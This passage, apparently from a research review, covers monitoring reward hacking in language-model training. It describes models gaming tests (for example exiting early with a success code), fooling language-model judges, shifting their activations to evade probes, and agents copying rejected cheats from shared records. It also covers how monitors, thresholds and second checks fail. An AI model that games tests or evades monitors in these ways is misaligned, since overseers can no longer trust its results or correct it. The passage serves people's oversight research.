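Both improved medical monitors reduced sycophancy to the level seen after training without a loophole, with almost no loss of accuracy. The biography judge stopped the hack as the researchers defined it, but the fact-checker supported only 32% of the claims in the resulting answers, compared with 49% after training without the loophole and 11% after unmonitored training.

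These improvements depended on tolerating many false alarms. In tests, the improved medical probe flagged 48% of honest answers. Screening can tolerate that many mistakes if generating another attempt takes little compute, but a human reviewer could not. The researchers also set the probes' sensitivity using labelled examples from the same tasks, which a developer facing an unknown hack would not have.

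These comparisons are strong evidence that an imperfect monitor can sometimes teach a small model not to use a known loophole. They all use the same model, which doesn't reason in writing, and training runs of at most 800 updates. A larger model might find subtler hacks or learn evasion faster. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method removed hacking completely without some loss of performance, and that better monitoring cannot replace careful design of the training tasks.

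### Prompted hacks and learned hacks

Before a model learns to hack, the developer has no examples of its hacks to train a monitor on, so developers usually prompt a model to cheat instead. Zhou and Tao cite work by Lichen Li and colleagues, who found that monitors trained on these prompted hacks may miss those that a model learns through reinforcement. Similarly, the biography probe caught 68% of the hallucinations in the data used to develop it, but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model learned to hack.

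Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, found a case where a monitor trained on another model's examples of cheating also caught the hacks a model later learned. A separate language model wrote honest and cheating solutions to programming problems. The researchers ran these solutions through OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, which did not yet hack, and trained the monitor on its internal states. After 360 reinforcement learning updates, GPT-OSS-20B cheated often. Without retraining, the monitor caught every hacked answer in a set of 553 and raised 14 false alarms.

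They then started again, this time using the monitor during training to lower the reward for suspicious passages. Heavily flagged answers lost their reward for passing the tests. Hacking stayed near zero for 720 updates in all three runs, and the models gave more honest, correct solutions than after ordinary training. A simpler probe worked about as well.

The examples showed the same kinds of exploit that the model later learned, such as ending the test program early with a success code. The researchers knew about these weaknesses in advance, and the prompt described them and forbade their use. HACKTRACE's training data also came from prompted shortcuts. So where the examples come from may matter less than whether they include the hack the model will learn in training, which is what a developer is least likely to know.

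The way training uses the monitor's score also affects whether the monitor keeps detecting hacks. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tried having the training algorithm calculate how changes to the model's weights would lower the score. By update 720, the monitor no longer flagged known hacks fed through the resulting models, whereas it still flagged nearly all of them when the score only changed the reward.

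### What a score near zero can mean

Penalising a monitor's score usually lowers the score, but a low score can accompany a high rate of hacking. When Zhou and Tao penalised early answers, the median score reached zero in three runs with very different hacking rates. They repeated the experiment with a simpler version that checked the model's reasoning only once, a quarter of the way through. The median was again zero in every run, while the hacking rates were 9%, 13% and 93%. The average score was lowest in the run with the most hacking.

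A probe gave an even more misleading result. Its score was about one billionth from the first recorded update onward, yet all three runs ended with hacking rates of 95–97%. The researchers had tested the probe on activations at the end of the model's code, but the training software applied it after an added question about whether the model had responded truthfully and the answer "Yes". At that position the probe gave almost the same score to everything, so the low scores were not a result of the model learning to evade it. Running a few known hacks through the training software beforehand would have exposed the fault.

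The runs differed sharply on hidden tests, which did not affect the reward. In the three runs with low hacking rates, 70–79% of the programs that passed the visible test also passed the hidden ones, compared with fewer than 4% in the other runs. With only 120 updates and three runs per method, the study can't establish how often a zero score hides hacking.

### Agents that copy a rejected cheat

Removing a hack from the training data doesn't remove it from places where other agents can read it. Vaid tested this with teams of agents whose weights never changed, so the results concern agents copying hacks while they work, not training. Each programming problem had one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade agents from treating test inputs specially and asked them to report any task they could not complete.

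In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission before it entered the team's shared record. It approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 (34%) of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, nearly always labelled "rejected", cheated themselves, compared with 4% of agents in an earlier experiment whose record contained only honest work. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% with an added line stating that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised its author.

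Accepting the cheat clearly encouraged agents to copy it, but the cheat also gave them working code for a test that honest solutions failed, and a rejection label doesn't change that. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread. Meanwhile, developers who record flagged hacks should keep them where other agents can't read them.

Honest teammates offered more protection if they spoke up early. After one agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, one planted cheat spread until 30% of agents were cheating, compared with 12% when there were warnings.

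Agents could also keep cheating after the example was gone. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem later in the same conversation, with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had not. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

However, not every model copies the cheats it sees. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. The experiments also gave agents no honest way to pass, which is when the incentive to cheat is strongest.

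### A second check outside training

Since falling flags can mean either less cheating or better concealment, the developer needs a second check that doesn't affect the reward.

Another language-model judge may not be independent enough. In the runs where training lowered the accuracy of one judge, Qwen3 235B, by 43%, Wong and colleagues also tested three judges from other companies that had not influenced the reward. The accuracy of those judges fell by 30–34%, because the model had learned tricks that worked on language-model judges in general.

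Hidden tests are a better second check where they exist, because a persuasive comment can't change a program's output. For tasks without tests, people can examine a random sample that includes attempts the monitor did not flag. If they find no hacks among n unflagged attempts, and would have recognised any, the developer can be about 95% confident that the hack rate among unflagged attempts is below 3/n, which is 1% when n is 300. The studies of human review showed that people miss some hacks, so the real upper limit is higher.

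The developer should also check the monitor itself by keeping a set of known hacks and rerunning them through the model as training continues. In one of Wong and colleagues' runs, a very sensitive probe prevented all hacking, so hidden tests would have shown no problem. But the model's activations had gradually changed to avoid the probe's many false alarms, and the share of stored hacks from other runs that the probe caught fell from 89% to 48%. If the model had discovered the loophole later, the probe would have missed about half of its hacks.

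The second check loses its value if the developer uses it too often to choose between models. Suppose that every training run ends in hidden hacking and the check wrongly clears one run in five. A developer who trains once has a 20% chance of being misled, but the chance rises to 67% if they retrain with new random seeds until a model passes, up to five runs in total.
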